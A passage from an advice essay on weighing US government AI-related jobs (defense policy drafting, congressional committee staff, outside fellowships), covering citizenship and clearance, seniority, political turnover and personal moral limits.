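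Policy officials have a better documented record. Scharre and Horowitz shaped the autonomous weapons directive from inside the Defense Department, and part of it has survived later changes of leadership. But an official who drafts rules depends on someone senior enough to sign them, so the verdict on these jobs probably depends most on whether such a person has asked for a stricter rule. If the leadership mainly wants faster approvals, the official may end up drafting rules that speed them up, or keeping quiet for years while waiting for a better moment.

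Congress is probably the best alternative for someone who wants rules that last. 80,000 Hours recommends the armed services and intelligence committees, whose staff oversee these uses of AI and help write the relevant laws. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and that adding a provision to one of these is easier than passing a separate law. People outside government can draft such provisions too.

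Some outside posts attract many applicants, however. The Federation of American Scientists received 3,700 applications for one program (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the organization could probably replace someone who declined. An applicant with a rare chance to write a rule that a senior official wants would give up little by turning down such a fellowship.

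### Citizenship, seniority, turnover and moral limits

Citizenship is the first thing to consider because of the clearance rules. Non-US citizens can still work at many think tanks, and some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents, according to 80,000 Hours. People outside the United States can apply the same five tests to their own governments, but they would need to redo the ratings in the table's last column using their own employment and secrecy laws.

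Seniority affects authority more than anything else about the applicant. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion is slow. Its older article divided the federal discretionary budget by the number of officials at each level and got about $700,000 a year per employee and $142 million per senior executive or political appointee. 80,000 Hours warns that this method counts the same money several times and probably overstates the influence of junior staff, so the true gap may be wider. A junior tester should therefore check how much authority the supervisor has, because the supervisor will usually decide what happens to a bad result.

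Political turnover limits how long that authority lasts. Someone who applies in January 2027 and waits a year for a clearance would start about a year before the next president takes office. Political appointees usually leave when the administration changes, while civil servants mostly stay but may have to carry out the opposite policy. A past donation to one party can also close off some jobs under the other. It makes sense to ask whether the work would still be useful if the next leadership cared less about safety, as a secure data center probably would be but a half-finished directive might not.

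Applicants should consider their personal moral limits before scoring the jobs. A person who will not help with any killing should rule out the targeting job and probably the weapons testing job, however high the other ratings are. Someone whose limit is domestic surveillance could accept some of those jobs but refuse a post protecting a database of Americans' messages. Applicants who are unsure of their limits can ask what the system did last month and consider whether they would have been willing to help.
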